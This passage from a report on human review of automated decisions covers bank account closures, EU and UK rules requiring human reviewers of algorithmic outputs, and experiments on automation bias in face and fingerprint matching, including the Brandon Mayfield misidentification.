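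| Closing an account | Usually none | Permanently | Required for contracts made since 28 April 2026, except in some cases of suspected crime |

The new closure rules also lengthen the usual notice from two months to 90 days. But because of the exceptions, a bank is least likely to explain a closure to customers it wrongly suspects of a crime, who most need to know the reason.

Banks have a serious argument for secrecy. A money launderer who learns which transactions gave him away will avoid them next time, and he may empty his other accounts before the police can act. Banks also face large fines for serving criminals, while an ordinary current account earns them little, so closing a suspicious account is often cheaper than investigating it.

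The customer cannot correct a mistake without knowing what it is. A restaurant owner whose cash deposits have alarmed the bank could produce till receipts, but only if somebody asks. British banks also share a fraud database run by Cifas, an industry body, and an entry there can lead other banks to refuse the customer an account for years. Cifas requires the evidence for an entry to be strong enough for a report to the police, which is a much higher standard than for closing an account. If three banks refuse somebody because of the same entry, their refusals are not independent evidence of fraud.

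### What complaints show about wrongful closures

British banks closed 453,230 accounts in 2025, up from 45,091 in 2016–17, and gave financial crime as the main reason in most cases, according to *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* (O'Donnell, 2026). The figure comes from a freedom of information request and includes justified closures.

Complaints give some idea of how often banks make mistakes when closing accounts. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, told MPs that complaints about closures rose by 44% in 2023/24. It upheld 36% of them, up from about 27%, according to Grampian Online's *Debanking complaints surge 44% as businesses hit by account closures*. By comparison, it upheld 26% of all complaints between April and June 2026, or 30% excluding disputes about car finance commission, according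 to its *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter 2026/27* (2026). The comparison is rough because the periods differ.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* (2026) gives more recent but less specific figures: 32,900 complaints about current accounts in 2025/26, down from 36,200 the year before, and 8,900 about electronic money accounts. Both categories include disputes about things other than account closures, such as refunds for fraud, so the fall in current account complaints does not mean that banks made fewer wrongful closures.

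The 36% is not a reliable estimate of the share of all 453,230 closures that were wrong. People who complain to an ombudsman are more likely than others to have a good case, and the ombudsman can uphold a complaint because the bank gave too little notice, even if its suspicion was reasonable. On the other hand, some innocent customers never complain, perhaps because the bank told them nothing they could dispute.

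The ombudsman can see evidence that the bank must keep from the customer, so it can check whether the bank's suspicion is justified, which the customer cannot do. But it reviews a closure only after the customer has complained to the bank, and by then the account may have been shut for months.

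## What do laws that require a human reviewer demand?

An ombudsman can review an account closure only after the customer has lost the use of the account. Several European laws try to involve a person earlier, before a machine's output becomes a decision, but they differ widely in what that person must do.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the token reviewer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the person has explicitly consented, or a law with suitable safeguards allows it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person express their views, contest the decision and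 have a human intervene.

Article 22 restricts decisions made without human involvement, but it does not require anyone to appoint a reviewer. An organisation can therefore avoid the restriction by involving a person. The easiest way would be to have a clerk approve whatever the software proposes, but joint guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, revised in February 2018, require the involvement to be meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's results without influencing them does not count.

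The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, after drivers sued Uber for closing their accounts when its software flagged them for suspected fraud. A lower court had accepted Uber's explanation that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was more than symbolic, so requiring two approvals may not be enough to count as meaningful human review.

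The test is harder to apply to the British officials who suspended Child Benefit over a flight. They ran a few basic checks and then stopped each payment themselves. But if their guidance told them to suspend payments to every family those checks did not rule out, they had little influence on the result.

Police and prosecutors come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Under Article 11, member states must prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Neither consent nor a contract creates an exception. A law can still authorise such a decision if it gives the person at least the right to human intervention, but that intervention may come after the person has been detained. The word "solely" also causes the same problem as in American police policies, because an officer who glances at two photographs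 before acting can claim to have made the decision.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

A lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor assessment of her from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It argued that the lender had made the decision and that it had only supplied a number.

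The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to give somebody a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice also saw a gap in people's protection if only the refusal counted as a decision, because the woman would then have to seek an explanation from the lender, which did not know how the score worked.

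A score is therefore more than advice if a loan officer refuses nearly everyone who falls below a certain level. The test is hard to apply because the Court did not define "strongly". A lender that follows the score 95% of the time may be copying it, or may be checking it and finding that it is usually right, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show which.

The ruling also makes it harder for an organisation to avoid responsibility by passing an alert to somebody else. SCHUFA remained answerable for a score that other companies used, whereas West Fargo's restriction on using a face match had no effect once Fargo's detectives had the result. The Court was interpreting the GDPR, so applying its reasoning to European police is an inference. In February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract, the Court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles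 actually applied to their data.

### Matches in air passenger data

The EU's Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016 gives airline passengers a firmer guarantee. Airlines send booking details, such as the itinerary and means of payment, to a passenger information unit in each country. Software compares the bookings with police databases and with criteria the unit has set in advance, which might describe a travel pattern common among smugglers. A person at the unit must then review every match individually, "by non-automated means". The police and other authorities who receive the results may not base a decision that harms a passenger on the automated processing alone.

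Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the scheme. The Court of Justice upheld the directive in June 2022 but read it narrowly, partly because the software was so often wrong. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers who checked the matches individually had found them incorrect for at least five of every six people identified. If the reviewers were right, the positive predictive value was at most about 17%, close to the 15% in the invented benefit agency example.

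The Court therefore held that national rules must give reviewers clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the software has discriminated. If a reviewer finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the match on. The unit must also document the review so that others can check whether it was lawful. When the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must follow the reviewer.

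The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human control. A reviewer who cannot find out why the software picked a passenger has little basis for checking that choice.

Requiring grounds for a reasonable suspicion comes close to requiring corroboration. But the reviewer may find those grounds in the booking that triggered the match, or in the police record it matched, without asking anyone for more information.

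### Article 14(5) of the AI Act, phrase by phrase

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bars organisations from acting or making decisions on the basis of certain biometric identifications unless each one has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" (European Commission, *Article 14*). These people must have the competence, training and authority the task requires.

The rule covers remote biometric identification. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers systems that identify people by comparing them with a database, without their active involvement and typically at a distance. A police search using a still from a security camera fits this definition, but unlocking a phone with one's face does not, because the phone only checks whether the user is its owner.

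"No action or decision" is broad. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions with serious effects, but these words, taken literally, cover a security guard who walks up to a customer because a camera has matched her with a list of shoplifters. The sentence also lacks the word "solely", so an organisation that relies on the identification needs the two reviewers even if it has other evidence. This is stricter than the harm from a mistake would justify for a polite question, but probably not too strict for an arrest.

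The two people must verify the identification, meaning that the face in the picture belongs to the person in the database. They do not have to verify that this person did anything wrong. If the fake ID card in the Lipps case carried Angela Lipps's own picture, any number of careful reviewers would have correctly confirmed the match.

"Separately" could mean only that each person makes and records their own confirmation, even if the second can see that the first has already agreed. A stricter reading is that each must reach a view without knowing the other's. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's preamble, favours the looser reading. It allows both reviewers to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, and suggests that it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. Recitals guide interpretation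 but do not bind courts. The rule's purpose supports the stricter reading, since a second person who defers to the first adds no independent check.

Even the strong reading does not make the reviewers' mistakes independent. Keeping the reviewers apart stops one from copying the other, but they still look at the same two photographs, and a resemblance that fools one may well fool the other. Suppose the software returns 100 wrong matches and a reviewer working alone would confirm 30 of them. If two reviewers made unrelated mistakes, both would confirm only 9. If the second repeats 80% of the first's mistakes, both confirm 24, so adding a second reviewer prevents 6 errors instead of 21.

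Article 14(5) doesn't define competence, training or authority. Article 14(4) gives some indication, since it requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits and override its output. They must also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving enough weight to contrary evidence. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that they need the "necessary support", which could include enough time. A European technical standard on human oversight may provide more detail, but it was still in development in December 2025, when Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, published its *Human oversight guideline*.

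The article applies only indirectly to the organisation that acts on a match. It requires the system's provider to build in suitable measures or to specify measures for the user to carry out, and Article 26 obliges the user to follow the provider's instructions. Vague instructions could therefore weaken the check.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the AI Act's high-risk rules cannot be avoided by adding a token reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a provider cannot move a system out of the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement. They also treat several linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, which should stop a company from splitting a system into parts that each look harmless.

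Under the Act's *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the system must be able to log who verified a match, which database was searched, and the image or other input that produced the match. The logs need not include the reviewers' reasons. Users must normally keep them for at least six months, which may be too short. In Florida, for example, police arrested Robert Dillon about eight months after the search that returned his photograph. European police must also document each use of the system in the case file, so some record should remain after the logs are deleted.

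### The exception for police and borders

The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border forces are exempt only if a law provides for it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the check as a condition of live facial recognition by police but omits the exception, which makes the protection sound firmer than it is. A country could require the check of a supermarket but not of its own police, although a wrongful arrest does far more harm than a wrongful request to leave a shop.

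A government could reasonably defend the exception when police are searching cameras for an abducted child, or when a border post has one officer on duty at night. The exception is harder to defend for a detective searching recorded footage, because the detective usually has days and a second look takes a colleague only a few minutes.

Two bans on acting on a single signal apply to the police even where the exception removes the second reviewer. The first covers live identification in public places, which the Act allows police to use only for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or locating suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output" of the system. They also need approval from a judge or an independent authority, although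 in urgent cases they may start first and request it within 24 hours. This approval covers the use of the cameras, normally before they have matched anybody, and does not assess whether a particular match is right. The second ban, in Article 26, applies the same "solely" test when police search recorded images.

The Act does not specify what police must add to the system's output. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's guidelines give the example of arresting and imprisoning someone on the system's identification alone, "without further checks". The Forum connects this example with the duty to have people verify a match. If a reviewer's agreement counts as a further check, police can comply with the prohibition without learning anything new about the suspect. Otherwise, they need other evidence, but the Act does not say how strong it must be.

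### When the duties apply

The bar on decisions based solely on live identification has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the two-person check, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 moved it to 2 December 2027. The same date now applies to the logs and to the prohibition covering searches of recorded images. Until then, European police searching old footage have to follow the more general wording of the Law Enforcement Directive.

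If a system is already in use by December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A stadium that installs face recognition in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never need a second reviewer under the Act.

### Britain's looser rule

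Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a more permissive rule, in force since February 2026. An organisation may now let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect people. It must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and have a human intervene if they want that. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health records and biometric data that identifies people, so the looser rule does not cover a shop's face matches.

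Under British law, a decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers. Similar rules apply to the police, who can sometimes withhold the safeguards for such decisions, for example to protect an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

Reviewing decisions afterwards can make sense, because a clerk who approves thousands of results a week adds little, while a reviewer who sees only disputed cases can spend longer on each and consider what the person has said. But people have to know about the decision and feel able to contest it. In Michigan, only about 7% of the fraud findings went through an appeal, although most of the others were wrong.

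### Another judge or another fact

| Law | How many reviewers | Must they work separately? | Authority they need | Are they recorded by name? | Must anyone find new evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | One, unless an exception applies | No | To change the decision, under the guidelines | Not under this article | No, but the reviewer should consider all relevant data |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | One, unless a law allows otherwise | No | Not specified | Not under this article | No |
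| Passenger Name Record Directive | One for every match | No | To stop the match from going to the police | Units must document the review and, as far as possible, log who consulted the data | No, but something must support a reasonable suspicion |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two, unless a law exempts police or border work | Yes, in a sense that remains unclear | "Necessary" authority, which includes being able to override the system | Yes | No |
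| AI Act, bars on decisions based "solely" on a match | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not under the bars themselves | Unclear |
| UK Act of 2025, general rule | None beforehand, one afterwards on request | No | Not specified | No | No, but the person may supply some |

Most of these laws require a person to review the information already held, but they don't require any new evidence. The American benefits rule of 1988 instead lists the facts an agency must confirm, and gives much less detail about who should check them. An official following that rule would have had to find out when a claimant earned the wages in a tax file. A reviewer under Article 22 could consider the annual total carefully and approve the debt without finding this out.

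Lawmakers have practical reasons to require a reviewer rather than specific evidence. The GDPR covers loans, jobs, insurance and much else, and nobody could list in advance the facts that matter to each decision. But Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers only biometric identification, where the typical mistakes are well known. It could have required one piece of evidence that does not depend on the face, such as a record of where the person was at the time.

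Some people also value human review for its own sake. Someone who loses a job or a benefit may feel owed a hearing from another person, even if software would have been just as accurate. A reviewer with the power to listen and to change the decision largely meets that need, but helps prevent wrongful actions only when the file contains evidence of a mistake. The missing fact often comes from the person affected, who may know about a cancelled flight or a job that ended in March, but most of these laws don't require anyone to ask them before acting.

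## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A law that requires human review assumes the reviewer can tell a wrong result from a right one. Psychologists have tested this most thoroughly with faces, because an experimenter who knows who is in each photograph can count the mistakes.

### Choosing from the software's list

When somebody applies for an Australian passport, software compares their photograph with existing passport photographs and returns the eight most similar. An officer then checks whether any of them shows the applicant under another name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) recreated this task with real passport photographs. Half the lists contained an older picture of the applicant, and the rest contained only lookalikes. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or say that nobody matched.

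The 24 passport officers were right 48.1% of the time, and 48 untrained people were right 47.6% of the time. Answering "nobody" every time would have scored 50% but missed every fraud. Officers with more years in the job did no better than newcomers. Seven specialist examiners, who spend much of their day comparing faces in detail, scored 69.1%. They picked fewer wrong faces than the officers but missed the right one just as often.

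The software in that test is more than a decade old, and current systems find the right person far more often, but that doesn't necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. White and colleagues suggest that their lists were hard because the computer had drawn the lookalikes from a huge database. A better search may find even closer lookalikes.

Choosing reviewers by ability could help more than giving them experience. Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) reports that seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces, scored 76% on a test of this kind, against 46% for students. An organisation would learn more about who should review matches by giving its staff such a test than by looking at their job titles.

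### People working with an accurate machine

Reviewers often see a decision instead of a list. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 84 pairs alone. For another 84, some also saw the answers of a simulated system, which the researchers based on a real algorithm but made wrong on two pairs. They told everyone exactly how accurate the system would be. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) ran a similar test in which 129 people judged each pair before seeing the system's answer.

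| Experiment | People alone | People shown the machine's answer | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, "same" or "different" only | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock, with a similarity score as well | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| Hua and colleagues | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

People were more accurate with the machine's help in every case, but they were less accurate than the machine alone. In the first row, the machine made 2 mistakes in 84 pairs, while the people using it made about 14, because they rejected many of its right answers and accepted some of its wrong ones. In a further experiment, Carragher and Hancock made the machine err only on pairs that people usually find easy, with unaided accuracy above 89%. Participants still often accepted the errors, so the difficulty of the pairs can't be the whole explanation.

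Some people use an automated system much better than others. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, gave 160 people a system that was right 95% of the time. On average they did worse than the system alone, but a few corrected all its mistakes and scored 100%. People who trusted automation more than their own judgement gained more from the system's help, as one would expect with such an accurate system, but the same trust would do harm if the system were usually wrong.

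These results don't mean police would do better without a reviewer. Half the pairs in these experiments showed the same person, whereas most candidates from a large database search may be the wrong person. A reviewer who sees only alerts can only reject matches, so if she wrongly overrules the machine, police lose a lead but don't arrest an innocent person as a result.

Review of this kind can therefore only reduce the number of false matches that go forward. But the false matches that an examiner confirms may gain credibility. A detective who is told that a trained examiner has identified the suspect may look for less evidence than one who is told that a computer has suggested a name.

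### How the machine's answer shifts a judgement

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured automation bias directly. They analysed answers from 343 volunteers, who each judged whether 12 difficult pairs of faces showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the photographs. The rest also saw a label reading "same person" or "different people", and each pair carried both labels equally often, regardless of the correct answer.

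| What volunteers saw | Accepted a true match | Accepted a false match |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

A label could have made volunteers look less carefully, or it could have changed how much resemblance they demanded before saying "same". Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. If H is the share of true matches that people accept and F the share of false ones, then:

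sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart, and a higher criterion means they demand more resemblance before calling a pair a match. Sensitivity was 1.24 with a "same" label and 1.38 with a "different" one, a difference that could be due to chance. The criterion rose from 0.05 to 0.27, which chance would not easily explain. Volunteers apparently saw the faces equally well under both labels but demanded more resemblance under the "different" label. Telling reviewers to concentrate harder may therefore do little about automation bias.

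Suppose software produces 100 matches, of which 20 are correct. At the rates in the table, reviewers who knew the software had labelled each pair "same" would confirm 14 of the correct matches and 20 of the 80 false ones. Reviewers who saw no label would confirm 14 correct matches and 15 false ones. Hiding the label would protect five innocent people, but reviewers would still wrongly confirm 15 others because the faces are hard to tell apart. The difference of five is uncertain because the volunteers who saw no labels were a separate group, and chance may explain part of it.

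Face recognition algorithms probably influence reviewers more when the pictures are poor, as they often are in police work. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm when masks covered part of the faces.

Other details in the file can mislead a reviewer too. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a robber's picture with three candidates, all of them presumably innocent. They randomly assigned each candidate a different background: convictions for similar crimes, being in prison at the time of the robbery, or military service. Among participants who picked somebody, 51% chose the man with the convictions, about twice as many as chose either of the others.

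In a second task, the candidates had random scores that supposedly came from the software. A high score made a face seem more similar to the robber's but did not make people more likely to pick it. The two tasks used men of different races, so the experiment can't show whether a criminal record is generally more misleading than a score. Most participants also failed an attention check.

If the effect is real, a detective who knows about a suspect's criminal record before he compares the photographs may see more resemblance because of it. If he then cites the record and the resemblance as separate evidence, as police did against Kimberlee Williams, the record may count twice.

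### Rare errors, short reviews and the cost of saying no

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants looked for mismatches, pairs of faces that showed two different people. Participants missed a quarter of the mismatches when these made up 50% of all pairs, and nearly half when they made up only 10%.

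Mueller and colleagues tested whether an accurate system solves this. Only 10% of their pairs were mismatched, and their system made no errors, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 100%, but nobody did. People who saw only "match" or "mismatch" also drifted towards answering "match". Those who saw a similarity score drifted less, apparently because the score showed when the system's confidence was low.

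How often a reviewer sees errors depends on the reviewer's place in the process. An analyst who sorts raw candidates from a national database will mostly see wrong ones and get used to rejecting them. If he does this well, most of the candidates he passes to his supervisor will be correct, and the supervisor will get used to approving them. A good first check can therefore make the second one worse, even if both people are equally able.

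Workload limits what a reviewer can do. Someone who must clear 400 alerts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, enough to compare two photographs but not to phone an employer. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants who had seen the faces for two seconds changed their answers after receiving the machine's output in 17.7% of trials, compared with 14.8% for those who had seen them for ten seconds.

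Sharing the review can also weaken it, because each person may rely on the other to check the alert, as the two groups of officers in the Denise Green case may have done.

A reviewer can also get into more trouble for overruling an alert than for approving it. If she clears a man who later commits a serious crime, everyone can see who let him go. If she confirms a false match, the software takes part of the blame, and she may never hear about the mistake. The threshold for acting, p > W / (W + M), applies to her too, but with the consequences for her in place of those for society. If she expects nine times as much trouble for a missed fraud as for a wrongful stop, her threshold is 10%. In the benefit agency example, 15% of alerts were correct, so she would protect herself best by approving all of them. Training her to recognise errors would not change that unless her managers also changed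 what they blame her for.

### What hospitals have learned from double-checking

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before a patient receives them. Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, planted two mistakes in a simulated emergency. When one nurse checked, 9% noticed that the dose was wrong for the patient's weight and 54% that the vial held the wrong drug. When two nurses checked, 33% caught the wrong dose and 100% caught the wrong drug.

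A second person helped catch both mistakes, but helped much more with the one visible on a label. Finding the wrong dose meant redoing a calculation, and two-thirds of the double checks still missed it. Mistakes in automated alerts differ in the same way. A reviewer can see that a burgundy Lexus is not a grey truck, but has to work out that a quarter's wages do not belong in a particular week.

Evidence from real wards is weaker. *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little good evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. For *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021), observers watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses in a children's hospital. The study found no clear benefit from double-checking where the rules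 required it, but fewer errors where nurses did it by choice.

The nurses who chose to check may have had a reason for doubt or been more careful, so the comparison doesn't prove that requiring a check makes it less effective. But most of the second nurses already knew the first nurse's answer, so what they did was closer to agreeing with a colleague than to rechecking the drug.

### Fingerprints and the second examiner

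Fingerprint laboratories have a similar rule that a second examiner must verify an identification. In *blind verification*, the second examiner does not know what the first one concluded.

In an experiment summarised by Stewart and Kukucka, Dror and Charlton (2006) gave fingerprint examiners prints they had judged in earlier cases. When told that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, the examiners changed 17% of their earlier conclusions. This shows that information from outside the prints can influence experts, though in this experiment the information did not come from a fellow examiner.

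Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) tested that situation in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*. They told some participants what a previous examiner had supposedly concluded. Novices tended to follow a wrong conclusion. Experts became more cautious, reaching fewer definite conclusions and making fewer errors than experts who had been told nothing. Experts therefore do not always repeat a colleague's answer when they know it, although these experts knew they were in a study and did not risk offending a colleague.

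*Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) provides the best evidence for independent checking. In the study, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. They made six false matches, and no other examiner who independently judged the same pairs repeated any of them, so blind verification would have caught all six. However, six is a small number, and few of the pairs may have been as confusing as the one that led to Brandon Mayfield's arrest.

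### How four examiners misidentified Brandon Mayfield

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed nearly 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. The fullest account of what followed is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Office of the Inspector General, the US Justice Department's internal watchdog.

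The FBI's computer searched a database covering tens of millions of people and returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. One examiner decided the print was his, a second verified this, and the head of their unit agreed. On 13 April Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and sent an examiner to Madrid to explain it.

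Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, someone whose testimony the authorities want to secure. They had found no record of him leaving the country, which was independent evidence against his involvement. Investigators adjusted their theory to fit the match, and the government's affidavit suggested that he might have travelled under a false name.

A court-appointed outside expert also confirmed the identification. At almost the same time, Spanish police matched the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield was released after 14 days in custody, according to a later review by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, and the FBI formally apologised.

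The two prints were unusually alike, which misled all four examiners. Forensic Resources, a website for defence lawyers, quotes the inspector general's warning that searching an enormous database creates an "elevated danger of encountering a close non-match". Once the examiners had seen Mayfield's print, they also began to find its features in blurred parts of the other print. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI’s Sloppy Work* (2006) reports the finding that they overlooked "important differences".

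The verifier knew from the start that a colleague had already identified Mayfield. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, a panel of outside specialists blamed a failure to follow the steps of examination and verification properly. In its summary of the panel's comments, the FBI laboratory added that the first examiner was a respected senior colleague with whom others were not expected to disagree.

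Blind verification might have prevented the arrest, but nobody can be sure. The court's expert had no career at the FBI to protect and still made the same mistake. But he knew the FBI's conclusion, so his agreement doesn't show what an examiner without that knowledge would have decided. The Spanish examiners also knew it, and they rejected the match. The FBI had their dissenting review more than three weeks before the arrest but tried to rebut it. It gave up the match only after Spain produced another man's print.

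The FBI later introduced blind verification for some comparisons, including cases that depend on a single identification.

### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules like these can do harm even when officials follow them. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and compared the duties these policies assign with research on what people can do.

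He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect. Requiring oversight anyway makes a flawed tool look safe, so an agency can adopt software the public would otherwise reject. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the clerk who approved its output. On this view, adding a reviewer is sometimes worse than having none, because without one the agency would have to defend the algorithm itself.

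Green would therefore shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to present evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

Outside the laboratory, reviewers do stop many errors. They rejected at least five of every six EU airline passenger matches and 96% of the objects that Omnilert's software flagged in schools. If those agencies had acted on every alert while waiting for proof that review worked, they would have harmed far more people. Courts can also enforce a duty to review, as the Amsterdam judges did against Uber.

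This reply refutes the claim that human review is useless, but Green's proposal doesn't depend on that claim. The passenger and school figures show that reviewers threw out many alerts, but not how many false alerts they confirmed. A screener who rejects every alert caused by an umbrella but confirms every alert caused by a realistic toy gun could still have a high rejection rate. An agency could meet Green's demand by measuring the errors that its reviewers miss, but few agencies have published such a figure.

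His fear that review lends false authority to software is harder to test. It fits the Fargo police chief's first defence of Angela Lipps's arrest, which relied on the approval of prosecutors and a judge. But officials might have defended the arrest some other way if nobody had reviewed the case, and a few examples can't show how often oversight rules help bad systems survive.

### Which designs help

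In the test by Hua and colleagues, participants judged each pair of faces before seeing the machine's answer, and could then change their minds. They switched from a wrong answer to the machine's right one 1,513 times, and from a right answer to its wrong one 138 times. The machine was right on 92% of pairs, but on the pairs it got wrong, the number of correct answers fell by 31% to 45%, depending on how long people had seen the faces. People who had described their own answer as a guess were the most likely to change it.

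Reviewers who write down their answer first can still abandon it, but the change is on record and the organisation can decide to use the original answer. For example, it could treat a match as confirmed only if the reviewer said "same" before learning the software's answer. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) found in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* that participants were generally more accurate with no answer from the machine than with a wrong one, which is a reason to expect this to help.

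A reviewer of alerts already knows that the software found a match, because she would not otherwise have been given the case. To hide the software's result from her, the organisation has to mix in pairs that the software did not match.

White and colleagues suggest testing staff by adding known matches to the lists they review. For police, a known false match is the more useful test. Stewart and Kukucka propose adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had already died. Airports use the same idea, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

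Planted errors make real ones seem less rare, so they may keep reviewers alert. They also let an agency estimate the share of errors that reviewers miss, a figure it otherwise lacks. The agency needs to plant a fair number of them for the estimate to be precise. If a reviewer confirms 15 of 50 planted false matches, her true error rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 44%. Somebody must also make sure a planted match never reaches an officer who might act on it.

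In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, a label influenced volunteers just as much when it supposedly came from a person as from a computer, even though more of them said they distrusted other people than computers. Blind verification, which hides the first reviewer's verdict from the second, removes that influence with little extra effort. It works only if the second reviewer also receives cases that the first one rejected; otherwise she can infer the verdict from receiving the file. It also needs a rule for disagreements, because a senior examiner who can overrule the second opinion will sometimes do so, as the FBI did with Spain's.

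A reviewer's written reasons are more useful if they are recorded before the decision than after it. People are good at justifying conclusions they have already reached, and a busy office soon develops a standard paragraph for doing so. If an examiner lists the features of a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's, any features added later will show in the record. The examiners in the Mayfield case had no such restraint. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of research, found that people think more critically if they know in advance that they must explain their reasoning to someone whose views they don't know. If they know what that person wants to hear, they tend to say it.

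Naming the reviewer has the least direct evidence behind it. In the closest experiment, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias than those who did not. But they expected an interview about how they had done, which is a much stronger form of accountability than a name in a log that nobody reads.

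No published experiment appears to have compared named with unnamed reviewers of police matches, benefit flags or frozen accounts. Naming reviewers clearly helps an investigator or a court find out who made a decision. Its effect on the quality of the decision could depend on which mistakes reviewers expect to be criticized for. A named official may look harder for errors if they expect criticism for wrongful stops, but has another reason to approve the alert if they expect it only for missed frauds. An agency could test this by planting the same false alerts in the caseloads of two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and naming only one group on its decision letters.

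## Have these rules reduced wrongful arrests?

A rule keeps innocent people out of jail only if detectives follow it and doing so stops arrests they would otherwise have made. Many police departments publish their rules, so they are easy to find. There is some evidence on whether officers follow them, much of it discouraging, and very little on whether wrongful arrests have fallen.

### Do detectives follow the rule?

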